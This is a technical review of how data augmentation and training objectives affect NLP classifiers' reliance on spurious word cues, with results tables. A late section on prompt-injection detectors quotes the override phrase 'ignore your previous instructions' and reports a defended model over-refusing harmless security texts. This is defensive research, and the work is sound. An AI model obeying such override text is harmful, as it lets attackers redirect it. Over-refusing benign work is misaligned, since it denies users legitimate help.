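| Model | SST-2 (reviews) | IMDB (reviews) | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +0.3 | −0.7 | +0.6 | −1.8 |
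| DeBERTaV3 | −0.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −3.0 |
| T5 | −1.6 | −0.7 | +3.4 | −1.2 |
| ModernBERT | −1.4 | −2.7 | +1.4 | −2.9 |

The gains on SNLI and the losses on MNLI are hard to reconcile, since both datasets use the same task and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both under similar instructions. MNLI's sentences are longer and come from more varied sources, so random edits may have more ways to change their meaning, but nobody has tested this.

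Jin and colleagues also compared 100 altered IMDB reviews with their originals, using BERT to represent each text as a vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.9957 for EDA and between 0.95 and 0.97 for three methods that rewrite more of the text. BERT's vectors for EDA's copies were thus nearly the same as those for the originals, which would help explain why a pretrained model gains so little from the copies.

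Marivate and Sefara had more success with simpler classifiers. They added five altered copies of each text and, to keep the amount of data equal, compared the result with a baseline that repeated each original six times. On news articles, logistic regression made fewer errors with either WordNet synonyms or word2vec neighbours. Using ten copies instead of five made little difference. The error on news fell from 12.14% to 12.10% with WordNet, and the error on tweets rose from 25.4% to 25.8% with word2vec. They measured only error on ordinary test data, so the classifiers may have relied on shortcuts as much as before.

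### Accuracy in new domains

If augmentation makes a classifier less dependent on accidental cues, it should help on texts from domains the classifier was not trained on. Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020) tested this in *SSMBA* by training on one domain, such as one category of Amazon products, and testing on the others. They trained recurrent and convolutional networks for sentiment, with ten random seeds each, and fine-tuned RoBERTa for natural language inference, with five seeds.

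SSMBA compared EDA with its own method, which has the same name as the paper. To make a copy of a text, the method hides or changes some of the words and has a masked language model predict words for those positions. The copy either keeps the original label or gets a new one from a classifier trained on the original data, whichever works better on validation data. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in points, relative to training without copies. ANLI is an inference dataset that people wrote to fool strong models, and its three rounds serve as domains.

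| Task and model | EDA, same domain | EDA, new domains | SSMBA, same domain | SSMBA, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, recurrent | −2.60 | −2.62 | +0.80 | +1.14 |
| Sentiment, convolutional | −2.55 | −1.98 | +0.43 | +0.70 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | −0.85 | −0.27 | +1.42 | +1.83 |
| ANLI, RoBERTa | +3.05 | −1.03 | +5.92 | 0.00 |

EDA lowered accuracy in new domains in all four cases. Conditional BERT, which chooses substitutes that fit the label, did little better. It raised the recurrent network's accuracy in new domains by 0.40 points and lowered RoBERTa's on MNLI by 0.27 points.

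SSMBA's gains are evidence that replacing words can help in new domains, but the replacement may not explain all of the improvement. On one category of clothing reviews, Ng and colleagues found that the method still beat the baseline when it corrupted 95% of the words. In that experiment, another classifier labelled the copies with probabilities, so the network could learn from those labels even when a copy no longer resembled the original review. On natural language inference, heavy corruption pushed accuracy below the baseline.

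Film reviews show how unstable these results are. Three studies tested EDA on transfer between IMDB, which has long reviews, and SST-2, which has short excerpts:

- Ng and colleagues averaged both directions, and EDA lowered the recurrent network's accuracy by 3.6 points but raised the convolutional network's by 2.1.
- Jin and colleagues trained on IMDB and used AUROC, a score based on how well a model's outputs separate two groups. It rose by 3.0 points on SST-2 and fell by 3.0 on Yelp reviews.
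- Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, trained RoBERTa-large on 1,707 IMDB reviews, and accuracy on SST-2 rose from 79.41% to 89.73%.

The 10-point gain is the best result for EDA in any of these studies, but it shrank when Bae and colleagues used larger training sets. With the official IMDB data, accuracy on SST-2 rose from 89.16% to 90.76%. Across six transfers between three sets of reviews, the average gain was 0.3 points. EDA may therefore have made up for a shortage of data, or the extra copies may have helped by prolonging training.

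Accuracy in a new domain measures a classifier's reliance on cues only indirectly, because the same shortcut can work in both the old domain and the new one. Amazon customers may use the same accidentally predictive words in every product category, and MNLI's crowd workers used "not" and "never" to write contradictions in every genre.

### Edited and hard examples

Bae and colleagues also tested on data where the usual cues are more likely to mislead. One set consists of texts that people edited slightly to change the correct label, as in contrast pairs. For natural language inference, they also used the "hard" parts of MNLI, which contain only examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. They trained RoBERTa-large on small datasets with three seeds and made one altered copy of each text. Here SSMBA's copies kept the original labels.

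| Task | Test | No copies | EDA | SSMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | ordinary | 94.13% | 93.58% | 93.60% |
| Sentiment | edited | 92.28% | 93.72% | 92.69% |
| Sexism | ordinary | 92.69% | 91.67% | 92.82% |
| Sexism | edited | 49.23% | 37.69% | 25.64% |
| Inference | ordinary | 87.50% | 86.59% | 87.16% |
| Inference | edited | 69.90% | 67.58% | 63.54% |
| Inference | MNLI hard, matched | 73.27% | 70.93% | 72.03% |
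| Inference | MNLI hard, mismatched | 73.97% | 71.12% | 72.95% |

In sentiment classification, EDA raised accuracy on the edited reviews by 1.44 points. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the unpaired standard error with 488 reviews is about 1.6 points.

The results for sexism are much worse. When people rewrote sexist sentences to make them harmless, the classifier trained without copies still called about half of them sexist. This error rate rose to 62% with EDA and 74% with SSMBA. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 130 sentences, which gives the differences a standard error of about 6 points. EDA's 11.5-point drop in accuracy is therefore borderline, while SSMBA's 23.6-point drop is too large to attribute to the choice of sentences. However, three seeds are few for a score that can vary so much between training runs.

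In natural language inference, EDA lowered scores by 0.9 points on the ordinary test and by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the hard parts of MNLI. If EDA had weakened the shortcut, scores should have fallen less on the hard examples than on the ordinary ones.

One possible reason is that keeping the original label on a copy with replaced words trains the classifier to ignore small changes in wording. This helps when "film" becomes "movie", but it hurts when a small change reverses the answer, as it does in every edited example. Sentiment classification may have suffered less because the opinion in a long film review usually depends on many words.

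These tests are more relevant to the question than hypothesis-only accuracy because they evaluate the classifier a developer would use, though they don't isolate a particular word.

### Replacing group names in hate speech data

In *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*, Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019) did what Nguyen left for later and targeted the suspect words. They worked with 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and a list of about 50 terms, such as "gay", "muslim" and "blind", that Dixon and colleagues had drawn up. They replaced these words in the training comments themselves instead of adding copies, trained a convolutional network, and averaged the results over ten runs. The replacements included:

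- a random choice among the word and its nearest GloVe neighbours
- a broader term from WordNet, starting the search between zero and five levels above the word
- the word's part of speech, so that "Muhammad" becomes "NOUN"
- a placeholder whose vector is the average of the word's vector and those of its neighbours

To measure ordinary performance they used AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random hateful comment a higher score than a random harmless one. To measure bias, they used about 77,000 template sentences, half of them hateful, such as "Being lesbian is great" and "Being lesbian is disgusting". For each term w, they computed AUC(w) on the sentences with the term and an equal number without it. The measure, which they call pAUC, adds up the differences from the overall AUC:

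pAUC = Σ_w |AUC − AUC(w)|

It is zero if the classifier performs equally well for every term.

| Replacement | AUC on Wikipedia comments | pAUC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.957 | 2.785 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.937 | 3.480 |
| WordNet, starting at the word's own level | 0.956 | 2.781 |
| WordNet, starting two levels up | 0.956 | 1.634 |
| Part of speech | 0.953 | 1.053 |
| Averaged vector | 0.955 | 0.629 |

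Replacing words with their neighbours made both results worse. The average difference between AUC(w) and the overall AUC, across 50 terms, rose from about 0.056 to 0.070. Part of this increase may reflect a poorer classifier, because the overall AUC on the template sentences also fell, from 0.948 to 0.910. Neighbours of a group name are often names of other groups, so a random swap can pass the association with hateful comments from one group to another.

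By a second measure, neighbour replacement helped. Badjatiya and colleagues gave the classifier texts that consisted of a single term and calculated how far its probability of "hateful" exceeded 50%, counting zero when it did not. Neighbour replacement lowered the average over the terms from 0.0144 to 0.0023. On a smaller set of tweets, with a different list of words, the same measure fell from 0.437 to 0.325 and AUC rose by 0.002. The template sentences are the better test because they have correct answers and look more like real comments, but since the two measures disagree, it is not certain that neighbour replacement does harm.

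The WordNet results depend on how far the replacement is from the original word in WordNet's hierarchy. At the lowest level, the program replaced "straight" with "homosexual" and "queer" with a slur, and the bias score did not improve. Further up, many group names became "person", which appears in all sorts of comments, and the score fell by 41%. At still higher levels, the program chose words such as "cause" and "entity", which fit few sentences, and the score did not improve further.

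The averaged vector has the best score, probably because it hides the group names from the classifier. On the single-term texts, the classifier's predictions were identical for every term. This suggests that Badjatiya and colleagues also replaced the terms in the test texts, so that the classifier received the same placeholder for "gay" as for "straight". Replacement prevents the classifier from treating the two words differently, but it does not show that a classifier can learn to classify comments fairly when the group names are left in. Without the names, a classifier may also miss abuse that depends on which group the comment is about.

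### The results side by side

The table lists the main results. Changes are in percentage points unless the table gives another unit. "Not tested" means the study did not measure reliance for that method.

| Method | Task | Change in ordinary accuracy | Change in reliance | Strength of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec neighbours (Nguyen) | SNLI | +0.30 | hypothesis-only accuracy −1.14 | weak: indirect, no repeated runs |
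| tf-idf samples (Nguyen) | SNLI | +0.24 | hypothesis-only accuracy −0.56 | weak: indirect, no repeated runs |
| WordNet synonyms (Nguyen) | SNLI | +0.52 | hypothesis-only accuracy −0.13 | weak: indirect, no repeated runs |
| PPDB synonyms (Nguyen) | SNLI | +0.66 | hypothesis-only accuracy +0.22 | weak: indirect, no repeated runs |
| WordNet synonyms with CheckList (Lu) | SNLI | +0.59 | 9 failure rates lower, 4 higher | very weak: sentiment tests, two methods mixed |
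| EDA (Longpre and colleagues) | MNLI, BERT | +0.95 to +2.74 | not tested | none for reliance, good for accuracy |
| EDA (Jin and colleagues) | reviews and inference | −3.0 to +3.4 | not tested on cues; mixed in new domains | very weak |
| EDA (Ng and colleagues) | sentiment | −2.6 | accuracy in new domains −2.0 to −2.6 | moderate: ten seeds, but cues may carry over |
| EDA (Ng and colleagues) | MNLI | −0.85 | accuracy in new domains −0.27 | moderate: five seeds, but cues may carry over |
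| EDA (Bae and colleagues) | sentiment | −0.55 | accuracy on edited texts +1.44 | moderate: full classifier, three seeds |
| EDA (Bae and colleagues) | sexism | −1.02 | accuracy on edited texts −11.54 | moderate: full classifier, small test set |
| EDA (Bae and colleagues) | inference | −0.91 | accuracy on hard examples −2.3 to −2.9 | moderate: full classifier, three seeds |
| GloVe neighbours, targeted (Badjatiya and colleagues) | hate speech, Wikipedia | AUC −0.020 | pAUC 25% higher (worse) | fairly strong: tests the words, but measures disagree |
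| WordNet, two levels up, targeted (Badjatiya and colleagues) | hate speech, Wikipedia | AUC −0.001 | pAUC 41% lower (better) | fairly strong, but the test may hide the words |

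## Adding examples in which the cue meets a different label

Adding entailment or neutral pairs with "sleeping" in the hypothesis makes the word less typical of contradictions, which copies that keep their labels can't do. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, examples of this kind were the ones that stopped networks from relying on the cue.

Balancing a single cue takes few added examples relative to the size of the training set. Román Jaimes counted 3,737 uses of "is sleeping", of which 3,214 were labeled contradiction. Adding about 5,900 uses with other labels, or 1% of the size of the training set, would lower the contradiction share to one third. The hard part is getting thousands of examples that have correct labels and differ enough from one another.

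### Repeating the exceptions

Most cues already have some exceptions in the training data, and the easiest approach is to repeat them. Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, tried this on MNLI with five words associated with the contradiction label: "not", "no", "any", "never" and "anything". They selected non-contradiction training pairs that had one of these words in the hypothesis but not in the premise, and added copies of these pairs to the training data, up to 50,000 extra examples.

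They also made synthetic examples by appending a meaningless phrase to the hypothesis, such as "and false is not true". The phrase adds the word "not" without changing what the hypothesis claims, so the original label still holds.

Their classifier was a recurrent network, a type of model older than BERT. They tested it on a balanced set of ordinary MNLI pairs that contained the five words, half of them contradictions, and on a "stress test" of hypotheses with appended phrases. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five runs, on the hard cases in each set, the pairs that contain a cue word but are not contradictions.

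| Change to training | All of MNLI | Hard cases, balanced set | Hard cases, stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 45.7% | 38.7% |
| 500 repeated examples | 69.7% | 46.3% | 40.2% |
| 20,000 repeated examples | 69.2% | 49.0% | 40.2% |
| 50,000 repeated examples | 69.1% | 47.9% | 42.1% |
| 500 synthetic examples | 69.8% | 45.7% | 65.8% |
| 20,000 synthetic examples | 70.0% | 45.9% | 68.3% |
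| 50,000 synthetic examples | 69.7% | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| Bag-of-words method, no added data | 68.4% | 56.3% | 48.0% |

On ordinary sentences, neither kind of added data helped much. The best result was 3.3 points above the baseline, and the baseline's score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. Overall accuracy on the balanced set implies that the original classifier got about 95% of the contradictions right, compared with 46% of the hard cases. With 50,000 repeated examples, the figures were about 93% and 48%.

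The synthetic examples raised accuracy on the stress test by almost 30 points, and 500 of them were enough for most of that gain. The classifier had evidently learned to ignore the appended phrases. Its response to "not" in ordinary sentences hardly changed, so the stress test alone made the problem look closer to solved than it was.

The last row of the table is a change to the model. Zhou and Bansal trained a second, simpler network that sees which words occur but not their order, and prevented the main network from using what the simple one could already predict. If F_G is the output from the word-only network and F_A the joint output of both, training uses

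F_L = (I − F_G(F_GᵀF_G)⁻¹F_Gᵀ) F_A

This is the component of F_A orthogonal to F_G. Accuracy rose by 10.6 points on the hard cases but fell by 1.4 points overall. It also rose by about 10 points on pairs whose shared words wrongly suggest entailment. The method doesn't need a list of cues. However, the classifier still got 44% of the hard cases wrong, and combining the method with added data didn't improve the results further.

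Zhou and Bansal conclude that simple changes to the data can't remove such biases. Their experiment shows this for repeated sentences and a fixed phrase. They expected more natural and varied synthetic examples to do better, but in 2020 these were expensive to produce.

### Editing the premise

A language model can now write them. Román Jaimes had one edit the premise and leave the hypothesis alone, so the cue stays exactly where it was while the correct label changes. The procedure has five steps:

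1. **Choose the pairs.** Rank bigrams with the log-frequency statistic and sample 14,631 training pairs that contain one of the top 20.
2. **Choose the new label.** Entailment becomes contradiction and contradiction becomes entailment. Half of the neutral pairs become entailments and the other half contradictions.
3. **Edit the premise.** OpenAI's gpt-5-mini changes as few words as possible to make the new label correct. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it moved two boys and their trampoline inside, which turned an entailment into a contradiction.
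4. **Check the result.** Two language models, gpt-5-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-flash, judge whether the edit is small, the sentence natural and the label right. They treat the premise as a complete description of the photo. The pair survives only if both approve.
5. **Continue training.** Take a classifier already trained on SNLI and train it for three more passes at a fiftieth of the original learning rate. Each pass uses the 14,631 originals, their edited versions and 29,262 other SNLI pairs, drawn afresh every time.

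For the test set, Román Jaimes applied the same procedure to SNLI's validation data and obtained 468 original examples and an edited version of each. Every hypothesis in this set occurs once with its old label and once with a new one. The share of examples containing "nobody is" that are labeled contradiction therefore falls from 100% to 50%.

| Training of ELECTRA-small | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on the test pairs | Consistency |
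|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then originals and edited versions only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Then the same, mixed with other SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Training only on the selected pairs and their edited versions lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.3 points, and the drop grew with the number of pairs. Mixing in an equal number of other SNLI pairs reduced the drop to 1.0 point without lowering consistency. Román Jaimes attributes this to drawing a new sample for every pass. But there was no comparison with a fixed sample, so mixing in any original data may be enough.

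The gain in consistency is much too large to be due to the choice of the 468 test pairs. But those pairs came from the same editor, instructions and judges as the training pairs, so part of the gain may come from the classifier learning how gpt-5-mini edits captions, and that part may not carry over to other sentences. Zhou and Bansal's synthetic examples helped enormously on test sentences built by the same rule but barely on ordinary ones. The 300 SNLI premises that Srikanth and Rudinger edited by hand would make a good independent test, because their edits also leave the hypothesis unchanged.

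The procedure also never creates a neutral pair. Neutral examples make up only a sixth of the selected and edited pairs, and the classifier is not trained on small edits that change a hypothesis from true to merely possible. The procedure adds entailments and contradictions for a cue such as "tall human", which is almost always neutral in SNLI, but no neutral examples for "nobody is".

### Swapping words for their antonyms

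In sentiment classification, a single word often decides the label, so a replacement program can produce the new examples without a language model. Antonyms, which can make a copy's original label wrong, are useful here because the label is changed along with the word. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, give the example "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". In their dataset of Amazon book reviews, "free" is a cue for negative reviews. Replacing "boring" with "interesting" gives a positive review that still contains "free".

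Their program first finds the words that decide the label. It trains a logistic regression, which gives each word a positive or negative weight, and takes the words with large weights as candidates. For each candidate, it looks for two reviews with opposite labels that are nearly identical after removing one candidate word from each, such as "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film". It measures the similarity of the remaining text using BERT's representations and keeps the word if its best match scores above 0.95. On film reviews this yielded 32 words, and human annotators agreed with 27 of them.

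The program then looks up antonyms and accepts only those whose weight has the opposite sign. It replaces every deciding word in a review, reverses the label and adds the result to the training data. Wang and Culotta tested the classifiers on ordinary reviews and on reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse the sentiment.

| Added to the training data | Films, ordinary | Films, edited | Books, ordinary | Books, edited |
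|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 61.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| Antonym swaps, words found by the program | 74.2% | 74.4% | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| Antonym swaps, words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| Reviews edited by people | 81.8% | 86.9% | not tested | not tested |

Accuracy on edited reviews rose by 11 to 24 points. The weight of "free" moved from −1.41 to −0.92, so the shortcut weakened but did not disappear. Most of the benefit came from the first hundred or so deciding words, which a person can list far faster than they can rewrite a thousand reviews.

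Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by 7.4 points on films with the automatic word list and by 13.6 points on books with the longer human list. Wang and Culotta describe the loss as slight and attribute it to the classifier relying less on cues that still work on ordinary reviews. But a program that changes every "good" to "bad" will also produce many reviews that nobody would write. Such crude edits seem to have caused much of the loss, since the reviews that people edited caused none on films.

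Antonyms are less useful for SNLI. Changing the hypothesis "The man is sleeping" to "The man is awake" may well reverse the label, but it also removes the cue "sleeping", so the new example doesn't change how often that cue appears with each label.

### What incomplete edits teach

People can write more natural examples than a dictionary can supply, but they tend to make the same few kinds of edit. Joshi and He analyse the consequences in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They extend their linear model, which predicts a label y of 1 or −1 from robust features, which always have the same relation to the label, and spurious features, which don't. The robust and spurious features have means yμ_r and yμ_s respectively.

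A perfect edit changes the label to −y and shifts the robust features by −2yμ_r, to where examples with the new label usually lie, but leaves the spurious features unchanged. Once the edited examples are added to the originals, each value of the spurious features occurs equally often with both labels, so the best linear model gives these features a weight of zero.

Any robust feature that the editors don't change also occurs equally often with both labels, so the model learns to ignore it. Suppose the premise describes two children eating pizza, and every edit replaces "eating" with "drinking" in the hypothesis. The model learns to compare verbs and may then miss the contradiction when the hypothesis describes three children eating. If the edits change too few of the features that determine the label, the model is less accurate than one trained without the edits.

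Joshi and He found the same pattern in SNLI pairs that crowd workers had edited. They grouped the edits by type, trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The table gives averages over five seeds.

| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
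| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Each type of edit helped on tests of the same type and hurt on tests of other types. Replacing longer phrases generalised better, probably because it covers more kinds of change. Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed.

Models trained on edited SNLI pairs did better on MNLI than models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, but only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise reports that adding edited pairs improved accuracy on other data, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs.

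Edited data can even strengthen a cue. When workers had to edit an example so that its label became contradiction, they often inserted a negation, as SNLI's original workers had done. Contradictions made up an even larger share of the hypotheses with "no", "not" or "n't" in the edited data than in ordinary SNLI. On stress-test pairs where negation misleads, accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary data and 49.6% after training on edited data. On natural MNLI pairs of the same kind, the accuracies were 63.3% and 55.7%, respectively.

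Román Jaimes's method avoids this failure because it keeps the hypothesis fixed, but it may create new cues in the premise. If gpt-5-mini often adds "inside" or "alone" to produce a contradiction, the classifier can learn those words. A developer should therefore recount the label shares in the premises as well as the hypotheses.

### Letting a language model rewrite the text

To get more varied edits, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without limiting it to small changes. Classifiers trained on these rewrites beat those trained on Wang and Culotta's antonym swaps on nearly every test. They also beat classifiers trained on human-edited reviews on most out-of-distribution tests, but did not beat them on test reviews that people had edited.

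*COBA*, which Jin and colleagues compared with EDA, rewrites text in a more structured way. A language model first breaks the text into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "(Their burger, feels, incredibly fresh)". Several trained classifiers then vote on which words matter. If most of them rely on a word, COBA treats the word as determining the label and changes the triples that contain it. If only a minority do, COBA treats the word as a possible shortcut and leaves its triple unchanged. It shuffles or deletes some of the remaining triples, and the language model turns the result into a new text with a different label.

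COBA raised a BERT classifier's accuracy on human-edited texts from 52.3% to 87.2% for film reviews and from 70.2% to 75.8% for SNLI. AutoCAD, an earlier automatic method, reached 86.1% and 75.6%, so COBA's more elaborate procedure made little difference on this test. Both methods may be unnecessary for reviews with a stronger model, since Bae and colleagues' RoBERTa-large reached 92% on edited film reviews with no added data.

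Ordinary accuracy also rose, by 3.9 points for BERT on SNLI and by 8.7 on MNLI. The MNLI gain is unusually large and should be replicated before anyone relies on it. When Jin and colleagues trained on IMDB and tested on SST-2, COBA raised AUROC from 63.2% to 83.2%. But AugGPT, which uses ChatGPT to produce varied texts without targeting cues, reached 83.0%. Most of the improvement on new data may therefore come from the variety of the added texts rather than from breaking the link between cues and labels.

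COBA's voting rule can fail on inference data. If every classifier relies on the same shortcut, the vote treats the cue as a word that determines the label, so COBA edits the cue instead of keeping it. This could easily happen with negation, which *UNMASK* found both BERT and RoBERTa using as a cue. Jin and colleagues do let developers add known cues to the protected list by hand.

Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024), in *RAZOR*, use a language model in a different way. They keep each label and replace the original text instead of adding a copy. Their program represents a text d by a vector g(d), which averages its words' positions weighted by their tf-idf scores. It then calculates

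γ(d) = 1 − average of cos(g(d), g(d′)) over all texts d′ with a different label

A text scores high when its words and their positions look unlike those found under other labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites the highest-scoring texts several times, a second query checks that the label still holds, and the program keeps the version with the lowest score.

This can lower the share of a cue's uses that fall under one label, because the original texts are removed and the choice of texts depends on their labels. Yang and colleagues report that the words "no" and "not" became 36% less frequent in a sample of 500 claims from FEVER, but they don't report the words' share under each label. Suppose 83 of 100 uses of a negation were in refuted claims, and all 36 uses that disappeared came from those claims. The share in refuted claims would fall from 83% to 73%, and the negation would still be a strong cue.

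The gains in accuracy are modest. On a version of FEVER's test set without the usual shortcuts, BERT scored 64.1% with the original training data, 65.2% with EDA and 66.7% with RAZOR. When BERT was trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, RAZOR raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 74.1%. RoBERTa gained only 1.2 points in the same test. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets rose slightly in all of these experiments.

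### False alarms in prompt-injection detectors

The same problem occurs in classifiers that detect prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions such as "ignore your previous instructions" into text that a language model will read. Developers often use a detector to block such text before it reaches the model. Because "ignore" is common in attacks and rare in ordinary requests, detectors learn it as a cue and block harmless questions, such as whether a programmer can ignore a warning in their code.

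*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless texts that each contain one, two or three such trigger words. Four open-source detectors classified between 0.9% and 57% of them correctly. PromptGuard scored lowest: it caught 97% of attacks but also blocked almost all of these harmless texts.

To fix this reliance on cue words in their own detector, Li and Liu ran it on every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single word is an attack, so any word the detector flagged was a cue. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using random combinations of these words, and retrained the detector from scratch with the new texts included.

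| Training | Harmless texts with trigger words | Other harmless texts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new texts | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| With the new texts | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |
| Regularisation instead of new texts | 86.7% | not reported | 65.5% |

The 1,000 texts made up just over 1% of the training data, and accuracy rose in all three columns. An existing regularisation method, which changes how the detector trains rather than its data, prevented about as many false alarms but missed many more attacks. The detector had to be retrained from scratch, because when Li and Liu only continued training the existing one, accuracy on harmless texts with trigger words reached just 68.1%.

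GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training texts and the NotInject test, following the same instructions, so the test probably overstates the benefit. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested whether such gains carry over to harmless prompts from other sources. Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar test prompts but left many on security-related prompts from public collections. Adding more examples of the same kind did not eliminate this difference. Shire and Kim did not test whether training examples resembling the public prompts would do so.

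A model can also keep relying on a cue in a narrower set of contexts. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examined SecAlign, a defence whose training included harmless security documents marked as safe. The defended model wrongly refused 3% to 7% of harmless texts with trigger words in everyday contexts, but 45% to 65% of those that also used security terms. The test had only 61 texts, but the difference is large. The paper attributes it to the model having learned to react to trigger words combined with security language. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that defences also reject harmless text because of its topic or the position of an instruction, and adding new uses of "ignore" to the training data would not correct those errors.

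Newer safety classifiers do much better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), four of them wrongly flagged 0% to 1.8% of the texts with one trigger word and 0% to 10.6% of those with three, so some still react to the words. A classifier can also get a low false-alarm rate by flagging very little, so developers need to check the share of attacks it catches as well.

### Choosing a remedy

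The right method depends on what the developer knows about the cue and on which part of the text determines the label.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Few labelled texts, and the aim is ordinary accuracy | Replace words with synonyms and keep the labels |
| The cue has a counterpart with the opposite association, and swapping them doesn't affect the label | Swap the two words and keep the labels |
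| The cue is known, it rarely occurs with other labels, and the rest of the text can be edited | Add examples with the cue and a different label |
| The cues are unknown, too numerous or spread over both sentences | Change the training objective |

Synonym replacement is worth trying first when a classifier has little pretraining and a few hundred examples, since it takes almost no effort. If a test shows that the classifier relies on the word "sleeping", more synonym replacement is unlikely to help.

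Examples containing SNLI's strongest cues need different labels. The hypothesis "Nobody is in the pool", for instance, becomes an entailment if the developer edits the premise to describe an empty pool. For sentiment, the developer would edit the words that express the opinion and leave the cue in place. The edits should vary in both cases, and the training data should still include many ordinary examples.

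Changing the training objective makes sense when nobody can list the cues. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, first identify the words that most affect a trained model's prediction. They hide these words more often in examples where the words alone make the label easy to guess, and then minimise

L = L_CE + λ · L_JSD

L_CE is the usual loss, and L_JSD measures how much the prediction changes when the words are hidden. With BERT on MNLI, accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.6% and accuracy on hard MNLI examples from 77.0% to 78.8%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 84.5%. Scores on HANS vary greatly between seeds, so the smaller gain on the hard examples may be more reliable. The method can also hide words that the model needs, such as "not" or "excellent", so it hides words only some of the time.

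Other objectives lower ordinary accuracy more. DBR cites earlier results in which giving less weight to easily guessed examples also brought BERT to 68.6% on HANS, but ordinary accuracy fell to 81.4%. In duplicate-question detection, the same method raised accuracy on a misleading test set from 33.5% to 57.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.0% to 85.2%. DBR reached only 41.8% on the misleading set but kept ordinary accuracy at 90.7%. A developer who expects misleading cases to be common might reasonably prefer the weighting method despite its larger loss in ordinary accuracy.
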